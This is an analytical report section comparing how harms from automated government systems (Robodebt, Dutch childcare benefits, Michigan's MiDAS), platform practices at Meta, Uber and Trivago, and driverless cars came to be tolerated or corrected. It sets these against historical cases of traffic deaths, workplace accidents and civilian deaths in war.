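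*Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. The resignation is strong evidence that the harm was politically unacceptable once exposed, though an election was only two months away and Rutte remained prime minister after it.

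About 69,500 parents had applied to the Dutch government for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023. By the end of 2025, the government had completed nearly all the main assessments and paid more than €1.7 billion. Parents it recognises as victims receive at least €30,000, and about €40,400 on average. Some are still waiting for compensation for additional losses, and the government aims to finish the payments by the end of 2027. Palmen, whose advice the tax authority ignored, is now the junior finance minister in charge of redress and signed the progress report published in February (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2026).

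Politicians have also begun to ask whether some parents are receiving too much compensation. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government (2026) acknowledges questions about a recent court ruling and press reports of possible overcompensation. This dispute is about the cost of the remedy and doesn't suggest that people have come to accept the original harm.

### Fraud accusations in Michigan

Michigan gave software more authority, using it to accuse people of fraud without any human involvement. The state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, after a recession had left it US$3.8 billion in debt to the federal government, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The agency used MiDAS to decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 and to search six years of older claims. The state later acknowledged that no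 human had double-checked the results and that the system had automatically added large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024).

The widely quoted error rate of 92 per cent is the share of appealed fraud accusations that were overturned, not the share of all accusations that were wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) traces it to a state auditor's finding that only 8 per cent of accusations were upheld on appeal. The auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified people in 2014, so many could not appeal in time.

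Unusually, the agency then checked accusations that nobody had appealed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state has acknowledged an error rate of 93 per cent where no human had reviewed the findings. In a batch that the agency reviewed in early 2017, the reversal rate was 47.5 per cent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). For the completed review of 62,784 cases, Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives a figure of 85 per cent. The rate depended on which cases the agency counted, but even in the batch with the lowest rate, the agency reversed nearly half of the accusations. In Michigan, successful appeals were a sign that many unchallenged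 accusations were also wrong.

The agency began refunding US$20.8 million in 2017. A class action that started in 2015 led to a further US$20 million settlement, which received a judge's final approval on 29 January 2024, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. MiDAS had accused about 40,000 people, but only about 8,100 were on the list of eligible claimants, according to the AI Incident Database.

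Bringing back human review did not guarantee good service. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that staff manually reviewed nearly all of 300,000 fraud referrals between January 2020 and December 2022. At the end of that period, the agency also had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had paid nothing on nearly 80 per cent of them. More caution was reasonable because the pandemic had brought a flood of claims, some of them fraudulent. But waiting months for money also harms honest claimants, even if nobody accuses them of anything.

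### From warning to correction

The table compares how long three practices lasted after people inside and outside the agency knew about them: debts based only on averaging in Australia, the all-or-nothing rule in the Netherlands, and fraud findings without human review in Michigan.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal warning | November 2014 | March 2017, possibly earlier | Not established |
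| Public exposure | December 2016 | August 2017 | 2015 |
| End of the practice | November 2019 | October 2019 | August 2015 |
| Exposure to end | 35 months | 26 months | Less than a year |
| Expected or actual end of main payments | July 2028 | End of 2027 | Early 2024 |

The public outcry over Robodebt came 25 months after the first legal warning, and the scheme continued for another 35 months after that. Secrecy alone therefore can't explain why it continued. But the public knew only that many debts were wrong, while the legal advice stayed hidden. The government gave way within ten months of the legal argument against the scheme reaching the Federal Court.

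Michigan stopped much sooner than Australia, perhaps partly because it could put staff back in charge of new cases before deciding what to do about old ones. If the Australian government admitted that averaging was unlawful, it would also be admitting that it owed refunds to hundreds of thousands of people, and the amount it owed grew with each month of delay.

In all three cases, the last main compensation payments come more than eight years after the practice ended, although many people received refunds or partial payments much earlier.

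### How much the software contributed

Robodebt's central calculation was a division that a clerk could do on paper. In 2015, before the online system, staff were already using averaging to raise debts by hand. The harm came mainly from a policy that broke the law. Peter Whiteford, an expert who advised the Royal Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging contradicted social security policies going back to the 1980s. The software increased the scale from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week. It also added errors, such as counting the same earnings twice when an employer's name was recorded in two different ways.

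In the Netherlands, the law and the courts' interpretation of it caused most of the financial harm. Even with a fair risk model, some parents would still have risked losing a year's benefit over a missing receipt. The model affected which parents faced that risk, and its use of nationality was a separate wrong. Software played the largest part in Michigan, because it issued the accusations itself, but officials had chosen to let it do so and to attach automatic fines.

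Better software would therefore have helped least in the Netherlands and most in Michigan. In Australia, a more accurate program would have needed fortnightly pay records, and collecting them would have reduced the savings the government wanted.

### Harms that never reach an inquiry

Inquiries tend to follow scandals, so these three cases can't show how often harms stay hidden. If 50 agencies ran equally harmful programs and five became scandals, the five inquiries would all describe outrage and reform, and none would cover the other 45 programs.

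The table similarly leaves out what may be the longest delays, because a harm that is still hidden has no end date. It also leaves out errors that an agency fixed within a week, because commissions rarely investigate them. The three scandals therefore can't show whether the typical delay is longer or shorter than theirs.

Chance and politics also affect what investigators examine. Australia's Royal Commission came after a change of government in 2022, and the Ombudsman had cleared the same scheme five years earlier. A favourable report is weak evidence that a system is safe if the investigator depends on the agency for documents.

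Investigators also know the outcome, which can make an early warning look more decisive than it did at the time. Governments receive many cautious legal opinions, and in 2014 lawyers advised only that Robodebt's averaging "may not" fit the law. The government had a much weaker excuse for ignoring hundreds of tribunal decisions.

The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. If such a body chose systems to audit at random, including ones that had attracted no complaints, it could estimate how many harms stay hidden.

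In 2023, Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a program built to select welfare applications for investigation, before any scandal. An early version had wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, so the developers adjusted its training data. In the 2023 pilot on real applications, the program was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city later gave journalists access to the model and the results.

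Australia's Department of Human Services also had discouraging test results before it launched its online system. But the government had counted the expected savings in its budget by the time of the 2015 pilot.

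## Company documents and enforcement files: online platforms

Online platforms have revenue forecasts to protect, just as Australia's government had a savings forecast when it launched Robodebt. Leaked documents from Meta show how its managers weighed the company's revenue forecasts against losses to users.

Meta's software decides which advertisers to ban and which users see each ad. In November 2025, Reuters described internal Meta documents about scam advertising. Late in 2024, the company had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud a day. A user who clicked on one was likely to see more, because the system treated the click as a sign of interest.

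The $16 billion includes income from ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as scams. Ads with clear signs of fraud earned about $7 billion a year, roughly 4 per cent of revenue. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1 per cent figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the company had later arrived at a lower number, but he declined to give it.

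### The price of a mistaken ban

Meta's 95 per cent threshold for banning an advertiser, like any such cut-off, implies a judgement about how many missed fraudsters are as bad as one wrongful ban. Suppose a platform can only ban an advertiser or do nothing, and 100 advertisers each have a 95 per cent likelihood of fraud. Banning them all stops about 95 fraudsters and removes about five honest businesses. If the platform is indifferent between banning them and doing nothing, it considers one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. An 80 per cent cut-off would imply a ratio of four to one.

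A ratio of 19 to one is hard to defend if users' losses count in full, although a wrongful ban can ruin a small shop and the software's estimates may have been unreliable. Meta also had a third option, which was to charge suspected scammers more, as it did from 2024 under a policy it called "penalty bids". Suppose an honest shop bids $8 for an advertising slot and a suspected scammer has to bid $12 to beat it. The shop gets the slot if the scammer can't afford $12, but otherwise the platform earns more from the scam than it would have earned from the shop. Stone said tests showed that scam reports fell and revenue fell slightly, so the policy apparently did some good at some cost to Meta.

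The rules on repeat offenders are harder to explain as caution. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Some difference is reasonable, because a large advertiser runs more ads and will attract more false alarms, but false alarms alone seem unlikely to account for 500 strikes.

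### A limit on lost revenue

Meta reportedly capped its losses from enforcement at 0.15 per cent of revenue, or about $135 million for the first half of 2025. The manager of the team that vetted suspect advertisers urged caution because of "specific revenue guardrails". These guardrails also covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake.

Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskier scam ads. If blocking an ad lost all its revenue, $135 million would have covered less than 4 per cent of that amount. The real share would be higher, because another advertiser can take the empty slot. Meta's targets give some support to Stone's claim that the figure was not a hard limit. The company planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025. That would be difficult under a strict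 0.15 per cent limit unless honest advertisers replaced nearly all the lost money.

Repeated scams alone don't show that a company tolerates them. Suppose two platforms each show 1,000 scam ads a day. One blocks every scam it can find, but new ones keep arriving. The other has a tool that would block 600 more, but its managers won't use it because of the lost revenue. Their scam counts are the same, but a written limit on lost revenue would distinguish them, because such a limit matters only when staff have a fix they would otherwise use. The limit also shows who decided to leave the harm in place.

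Meta's reported limit on enforcement was a share of its own revenue, so it didn't depend on how much money the ads cost users. Having a limit isn't necessarily wrong, since no company can spend endlessly on enforcement.

The documents about China are stronger evidence of acceptance because they show managers choosing to keep a level of harm they knew about and had a working way to reduce. Meta calculated in 2024 that about 19 per cent of its advertising revenue from China, more than $3 billion a year, came from scams and other banned content. A special team helped cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16 per cent. In a February 2025 document, managers dropped the aim of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and chose to "maintain the % of global harm" from China.

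Stone said that the team was always temporary, that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, and that the company was concentrating on the highest-risk harms worldwide. This explanation could justify moving staff from China to places where the harms were worse, but it fits less well with an exchange in May 2025. An employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind a group of offending accounts, and a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

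Other staff had not accepted the harm. Safety staff warned in April 2024 that Meta needed to invest significantly in reducing it, and one employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer".

### Taiwan's fines and Japan's searches

Meta's staff believed that verifying every advertiser's identity would reduce scams. They estimated that it would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8 per cent. Meta adopted what the documents call a "reactive only" stance, under which it would verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

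Taiwan's regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Like the penalty in the insurer example, the fine was large enough to remove the company's gain from the harm.

Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96 per cent, though it also introduced its own scanning system and a reporting portal. Meta's tests in places with compulsory verification found that scam ads fell immediately by up to 29 per cent, but its software then showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries. Staff who studied this wrote that the harm would move there along with the revenue.

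In Japan, regulators judged Meta by searching its public ad library for scams. Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran the searches themselves and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. This made the search results a worse guide to the number of scams elsewhere on the platform, an example of adversarial Goodhart. Stone pointed out that the deleted ads also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram, so the searches protected some users. But the staff's stated purpose was to make scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", which suggests they thought those people still cared about scams.

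### Lawsuits and regulators since the leak

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam ads in December 2025. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, followed in April 2026 and Santa Clara County in May. The April and May complaints both cite the revenue guardrails, according to CBS News' *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California*. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. Meta calls that suit "unfounded", according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*. These suits show that public officials object, but they rely heavily on the documents Reuters described, so they add little independent evidence about what Meta knew.

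Victims have had little success in court so far. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two suits over ads for a stock fraud. Meta invoked Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The defence worked against plaintiffs who complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. It failed at first against plaintiffs who alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text, but in June the court dismissed their case too, because federal securities law overrode their claims.

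An exchange in the second case shows how automation can complicate blame. The judge wrote that even a cursory look at the ad would have aroused suspicion. Meta answered that software had reviewed the ad and no person had looked at it. The judge found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software.

The most serious response came on 3 December 2026, when the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. It reports that millions of scam ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission saw evidence that the risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk reports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to WPXI's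 *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*.

Those removals are hard to compare with the 15 billion scam ads that users saw each day, because a platform can show a single ad thousands of times. Meta has also cited a fall of more than half in user reports of scam ads, but the Commission found that Meta did not give users adequate tools for reporting them. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudulent messages, which might discourage users from reporting ads.

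If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its annual revenue. For 2025, that would be more than $12 billion, over 12 times the largest penalty that Meta's documents anticipated. A maximum fine would be large enough to change the calculations in those documents, though the Commission may impose much less.

### What leaked documents leave out

Stone complained that the documents Reuters saw "present a selective view". A leak may include a manager's cautious email but no record of the meeting that overruled it. The documents also lack the detail an outsider would need to check how staff made the estimates in them.

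A proposal can also be mistaken for a decision. In November 2024, Meta's staff drew up a plan to voluntarily verify all advertisers, to be announced in early 2025. The company postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. A reader who saw only the November document would have thought much better of Meta than one who also saw the later ones. A single document could also make Meta look worse than it is. One recorded a decision by Meta's leadership to act only in response to impending regulation, but Stone denies that this is company policy.

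It is also difficult to compare Meta with other companies, because nobody has leaked similar documents from Google or TikTok. Such documents would not exist at a company that never measured its scam revenue. A British regulator linked Meta's products to 54 per cent of payment scam losses in 2023, which is some outside evidence that its problem was unusually large. The lawsuits could supply the missing context if courts order Meta to hand over the rest of its files.

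### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

An earlier set of leaked documents concerns how Facebook ordered posts in its news feed. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour posts likely to prompt "meaningful social interactions" between people, which it said would be better for users' well-being. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook measured these interactions by giving one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment.

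The points did not depend on whether people were having a conversation or a quarrel. A post about a neighbour's new baby with 100 likes and two substantial comments would score 160, while an insulting post about politics with 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and ten substantial comments would score 420.

Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts, and political parties in Europe told the company that they were posting more attacks because attacks spread further. In 2020 Facebook stopped using predicted resharing to boost political and health posts. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it would materially reduce interactions. This is another limit on fixing a side harm, set by engagement instead of revenue. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before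 it existed.

The Washington Post reported that in September 2020, after years of internal argument, Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in its ranking of posts to zero. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and were just as active. Managers may therefore tolerate a harm because they overestimate what they would lose by reducing it.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of feed ranking by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not change significantly. The experiment began more than two years after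 the 2018 change and did not reverse it for everyone, so it can't show whether the change altered how parties and publishers behaved.

In an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when users saw less hostility. Together, the experiments support the staff's concern about what the ranking showed people, but are much weaker evidence that it transformed anyone's politics.

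### Uber's automatic deactivations

Regulators can investigate a company directly, without waiting for a leak. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. The case began in 2020, when a human rights group complained to the French data regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam.

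Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, which, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, included taking needless detours that raised the fare and accepting rides with no intention of completing them. A detour does not prove fraud, since a driver may leave the usual route to avoid a closed road. The software also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. The authority found that no human took part in these decisions, although blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber.

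Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivation. It considers the fine disproportionate, pointing out that it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human review and a chance to contest decisions.

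The public findings concern how Uber made the decisions and what it told drivers. They don't include the number of mistaken deactivations, or show that Uber put a price on mistakes as Meta's managers apparently did. The conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), and the authority says Uber has since ended the violations, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Uber soll in den Niederlanden 825 Millionen Euro Strafe zahlen*. The case is therefore evidence that Uber corrected its practices and that a regulator still objected to them years later. Drivers will benefit only if the people who now review the drivers the software flags have the time and authority to overrule it.

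### Trivago's hotel rankings

Trivago, a hotel comparison site, told Australians that it would help them find the best deal on a room. The Federal Court of Australia ruled in 2020 that this was misleading, because Trivago's ranking formula gave heavy weight to the fee each booking site paid it per click. In about two-thirds of listings, the offer Trivago displayed most prominently cost more than another offer for the same hotel.

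In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million. This was less than the roughly A$58 million in fees that Trivago had admitted receiving from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest.

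## Historical comparison: deaths and injuries from traffic, work and war

Most of the automated systems described so far are less than 20 years old, so it is too early to know whether people will still object to their harms in 2050. Traffic, industrial work and war have killed people as a side effect for much longer. In each case, some group tolerated many deaths for decades, and other people later found ways to reduce some of the harm.

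### Who the streets were for

In 1910 most Americans thought of a city street as a public space where people could walk, sell things and let their children play. If a driver went faster than a horse and hit someone, they held the driver solely responsible, according to Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007), a history of jaywalking. Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians. Half of those pedestrians were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*.

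The public was furious about traffic deaths. Bereaved parents dedicated monuments to dead children, and floats in safety parades portrayed cars as demons. Juries tended to make the car owner pay, no matter who had caused the accident. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring cars to have a device that shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The car industry paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by about seven to one.

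The vote frightened the industry even though the industry won. Speed was the main reason to buy a car, and many people still thought cars should not be driven fast on city streets. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already argued that the solution was to persuade people that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon".

One method was ridicule. Motorists' groups promoted the word "jaywalker" for anyone who crossed a street in the wrong place. A "jay" was an ignorant person from the countryside. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians that they were jaywalking. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that required pedestrians to cross downtown streets at crosswalks. Police there usually blew a whistle at offenders instead of fining them, so that bystanders would laugh. Other cities copied the code.

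The industry also supplied the statistics. In 1924 a trade association of car makers set up a news service. Newspapers filled in a form about each local accident, and the association decided who was to blame and sent back the totals. Before any completed forms came back, George Graham, who organised the service, had said that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November a New York traffic judge had noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. Norton found the word in 124 articles in five big newspapers that year, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922.

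Without hiding the deaths, these efforts changed who was supposed to prevent them. A child's death became a reason to teach other children to stay out of the road instead of a reason to slow down cars. Some pedestrians gave in, which is closer to resignation than to acceptance. The Los Angeles code let them stop traffic by raising a hand, but nobody tried it because nobody believed drivers would stop. Not all police chiefs had accepted fast cars either. Two-thirds of those who answered a 1926 survey still wanted compulsory speed limiters.

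Other historians think the industry had less influence. Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, argued that the public chose cars because people preferred to drive. The Cincinnati vote doesn't settle this, because although the result was extremely lopsided, it followed a one-sided campaign. Norton's evidence is strongest on what the industry tried to do. How often newspapers used a word is weaker evidence of what their readers believed, especially as more of those readers were buying cars.

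### Safer roads and the 1966 laws

Driving has become much safer per mile. Crashes killed 18 people for every 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 and 1.7 in 1997, according to *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999), a review by the CDC, the US public health agency. The review attributes much of the later progress to two federal laws that allowed the government to set safety standards for vehicles and highways. Both passed in 1966, after the death rate had risen for five years in a row.

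William Haddon, the doctor who ran the new federal safety agency, studied crashes as he would a disease. He looked for causes in the driver, the vehicle and the road, and considered what happened before, during and after the impact. Even when a driver makes a mistake, such as falling asleep, a barrier between the lanes can keep it from killing someone else. Manufacturers began to fit steering wheels that absorbed energy and windshields that resisted shattering, and highway departments installed guardrails and poles that broke away on impact. By 1970 the death rate was falling again.

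The laws can't explain the whole improvement. The rate fell by just under 3 per cent a year from 1925 to 1966, when it reached about 5.5, and it has fallen at almost the same pace since. Safety was therefore improving during the decades when the industry was blaming pedestrians. The laws may still have revived a trend that had stalled, and later gains may have been impossible without them.

Deaths per mile can also overstate how much safer people have become. If a woman moves to a distant suburb and drives twice as far to work on a slightly safer road, her risk per mile falls but her chance of dying in a crash rises. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* reports that deaths per mile fell by 93 per cent between 1923 and 2023, while deaths per person fell by 56 per cent from their peak in 1937. Total deaths rose from 4,200 in 1913 to 44,762 in 2023.

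Road crashes killed about 36,640 Americans in 2025, or about 100 a day, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles was the second lowest since the agency began its current records in 1975. In 2026 the agency delayed for two years a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars, as Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. The agency had estimated that the rule would prevent 362 deaths once fully in force.

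### Driverless cars and a familiar death toll

The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state highway safety offices, thinks Americans hold driverless cars to an unfair standard. In *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), its chief executive says people expect these cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" more than 36,000 deaths a year from human driving.

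The research he cites is an independent study of Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Waymo had to report even minor scrapes, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this was 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places, with 81 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries. The reduction in all these crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco.

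Waymo's own analysis is larger and gives almost the same result. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026.

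Many of the remaining crashes are probably not Waymo's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported to the federal government over seven months. In 72 of them, someone else ran into the Waymo, most often from behind. When the Waymo contributed to a crash, it was usually by being too cautious, for example by stopping in a bad place.

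The mileage is still too small for a reliable comparison of deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would kill about three people in 270 million miles, and a difference between three deaths and one could easily be due to chance. The software also keeps changing, as Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua, so the older miles may be weak evidence about today's cars.

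In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's freeway driving, calling it an "imminent hazard", although nobody had been hurt. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in every city. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, and had started bringing the rides back in late July after making corrections that did not work.

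California's regulators treated near misses as a fault even though every car had come through undamaged. At NASA before the Challenger disaster, by contrast, each safe landing made damaged seals look more normal. The regulators also didn't accept a good average as an excuse for a specific problem. Waymo still needs to stop driving into construction zones, even if it has 82 per cent fewer injury crashes.

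The same distinction helps separate justified tolerance from normalised harm. Suppose driverless cars replaced every human driver and cut road deaths by 80 per cent. About 7,300 Americans would still die each year, but tolerating those deaths for a time could be reasonable, because almost everyone would be safer and might well prefer the new risk. It would stop being justified if engineers found an affordable way to save another 2,000 people and operators ignored it because their cars were already safer than human drivers. Human driving is a low standard, partly because of the dangers Americans got used to in the 1920s. Reimer thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they spread.

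At a conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a future death caused by one of the company's cars. She said she believed society would accept it, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She also said that Waymo talks about "when" this will happen, not "whether", and plans for it. Daily Dot reported a backlash from people who found her remarks callous.

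A company can plan for a death without accepting it in the sense used here, since the plan might be to take every car off the road until engineers find the fault. A competitor's experience suggests that acceptance is far from guaranteed. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after a human driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because it believed the company had withheld information, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis a year later.

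### A fixed price for injuries at work

Employers in the nineteenth century had little financial reason to prevent accidents. An injured worker could sue, but he usually lost if he had known the job was dangerous, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if he had been careless himself. Witt, in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, calls these rules "daunting obstacles". Workers responded by setting up their own insurance cooperatives, which Witt (2004) describes in *The accidental Republic*. According to Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, the family of a man who died at work received about half a year of his earnings on average, and many families got nothing.

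Accidents cost companies little, and this affected how they worked. American coal mines used methods that produced more coal per worker than British methods did, but needed more blasting and made supervision harder. Between 1900 and 1904, 3.53 of every 1,000 workers in American soft-coal mines died each year, compared with 1.28 in British mines, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*.

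As with traffic deaths, people often blamed the victims of railway accidents. Railway workers had to step between moving freight cars to connect them, and many people dismissed those who were crushed as "careless, drunk, or dumb", in the words of Jessie Singer, whose book is discussed in History News Network's *Deconstructing the Meaning and Politics of "Accidents"*. In 1889 and 1890 a federal commission published the first national railway accident statistics, which showed how dangerous the work was. Congress made automatic couplers compulsory in 1893. Coupling accidents killed 1.73 of every 1,000 train crew members in 1889 and 0.78 in 1901. Workers are unlikely to have become twice as careful in 12 years, so the old equipment was probably a major cause. The new couplers also made trains more productive, which gave railways another reason to adopt them.

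From 1910 the states began to replace lawsuits with fixed payments that an employer owed regardless of who was at fault. New York passed the first modern law, and 39 other states had followed by the end of the decade, according to Witt. New Jersey's 1911 law set typical payments for deaths. The employer paid the widow and children 45 per cent of the worker's wage for up to 300 weeks, with a minimum of $5 and a maximum of $10 a week, plus $100 for the funeral. For a man on the average wage of $14.83 a week, these payments were worth about $1,840 at the time of his death, or two and a half years' pay.

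Employers could now predict what injuries would cost. Fishback and Kantor calculate from typical manufacturing accident rates that an insurer could expect to pay $8.81 a year for each New Jersey worker. A factory with 1,000 workers could therefore budget about $8,800 a year for roughly two deaths, ten permanent injuries such as a lost hand, and 120 injuries that kept someone at home for a while. This looks like an extreme case of acceptance, since the deaths had become an ordinary business expense.

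But the price also made prevention profitable. Suppose a machine guard costs $1,000 and prevents one death. Under the old rules, the death would have cost the employer about $370 on average, so he would have lost $630 by installing the guard. At $1,840 per death, he saves $840. Aldrich writes that large companies suddenly became interested in safety. They put guards on machines, set up safety departments and in 1913 founded the National Safety Council to share information.

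Aldrich gives these rates per million hours worked:

| | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the steel industry | 0.40 (1910–13) | 0.13 (1937–39) |
| Injuries in the steel industry | 44.1 (1910–13) | 11.7 (1937–39) |
| Injuries in all manufacturing | 24.2 (1926) | 14.9 (1939) |
| Injuries in coal mining | 89.9 (1931) | 69.5 (1939) |

Only the steel figures go back to the time when states were introducing the laws, and other things changed in the same decades. For example, electric power removed dangerous belts and shafts from factories, and workers stayed longer in their jobs, so fewer were beginners. The studies that Fishback and Kantor cite are better evidence of the laws' effect. In those studies, compensation was associated with fewer deaths in manufacturing but more in coal mining.

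The coal result shows that making employers pay for injuries doesn't always prevent them. Preventing accidents was expensive in mines because men worked in separate rooms that a foreman could rarely check, and Fishback and Kantor suggest that this may be why the laws failed there. Better compensation may also have made some miners less careful. In any industry, small companies had little incentive to prevent accidents, because they paid about the same insurance premium however many workers they injured. Mine owners also had influence over the safety rules, and Fishback found that large coal companies pressed for regulations that inspectors enforced more against miners than against employers.

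Workers in dangerous jobs bore part of the cost through somewhat lower wages, though unions mostly prevented this for their members. Fishback and Kantor argue that workers still gained, because most had been unable to buy enough accident insurance on their own and had relied on savings.

The laws raised the payment and removed the need to win a dispute. In Ohio in 1915, only 2.9 per cent of the families of workers who died received nothing.

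### Civilian deaths in war

The law of war openly permits some harm as a side effect. Its reasoning resembles the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence. In a common version, an act with a foreseeable bad effect can be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the harm.

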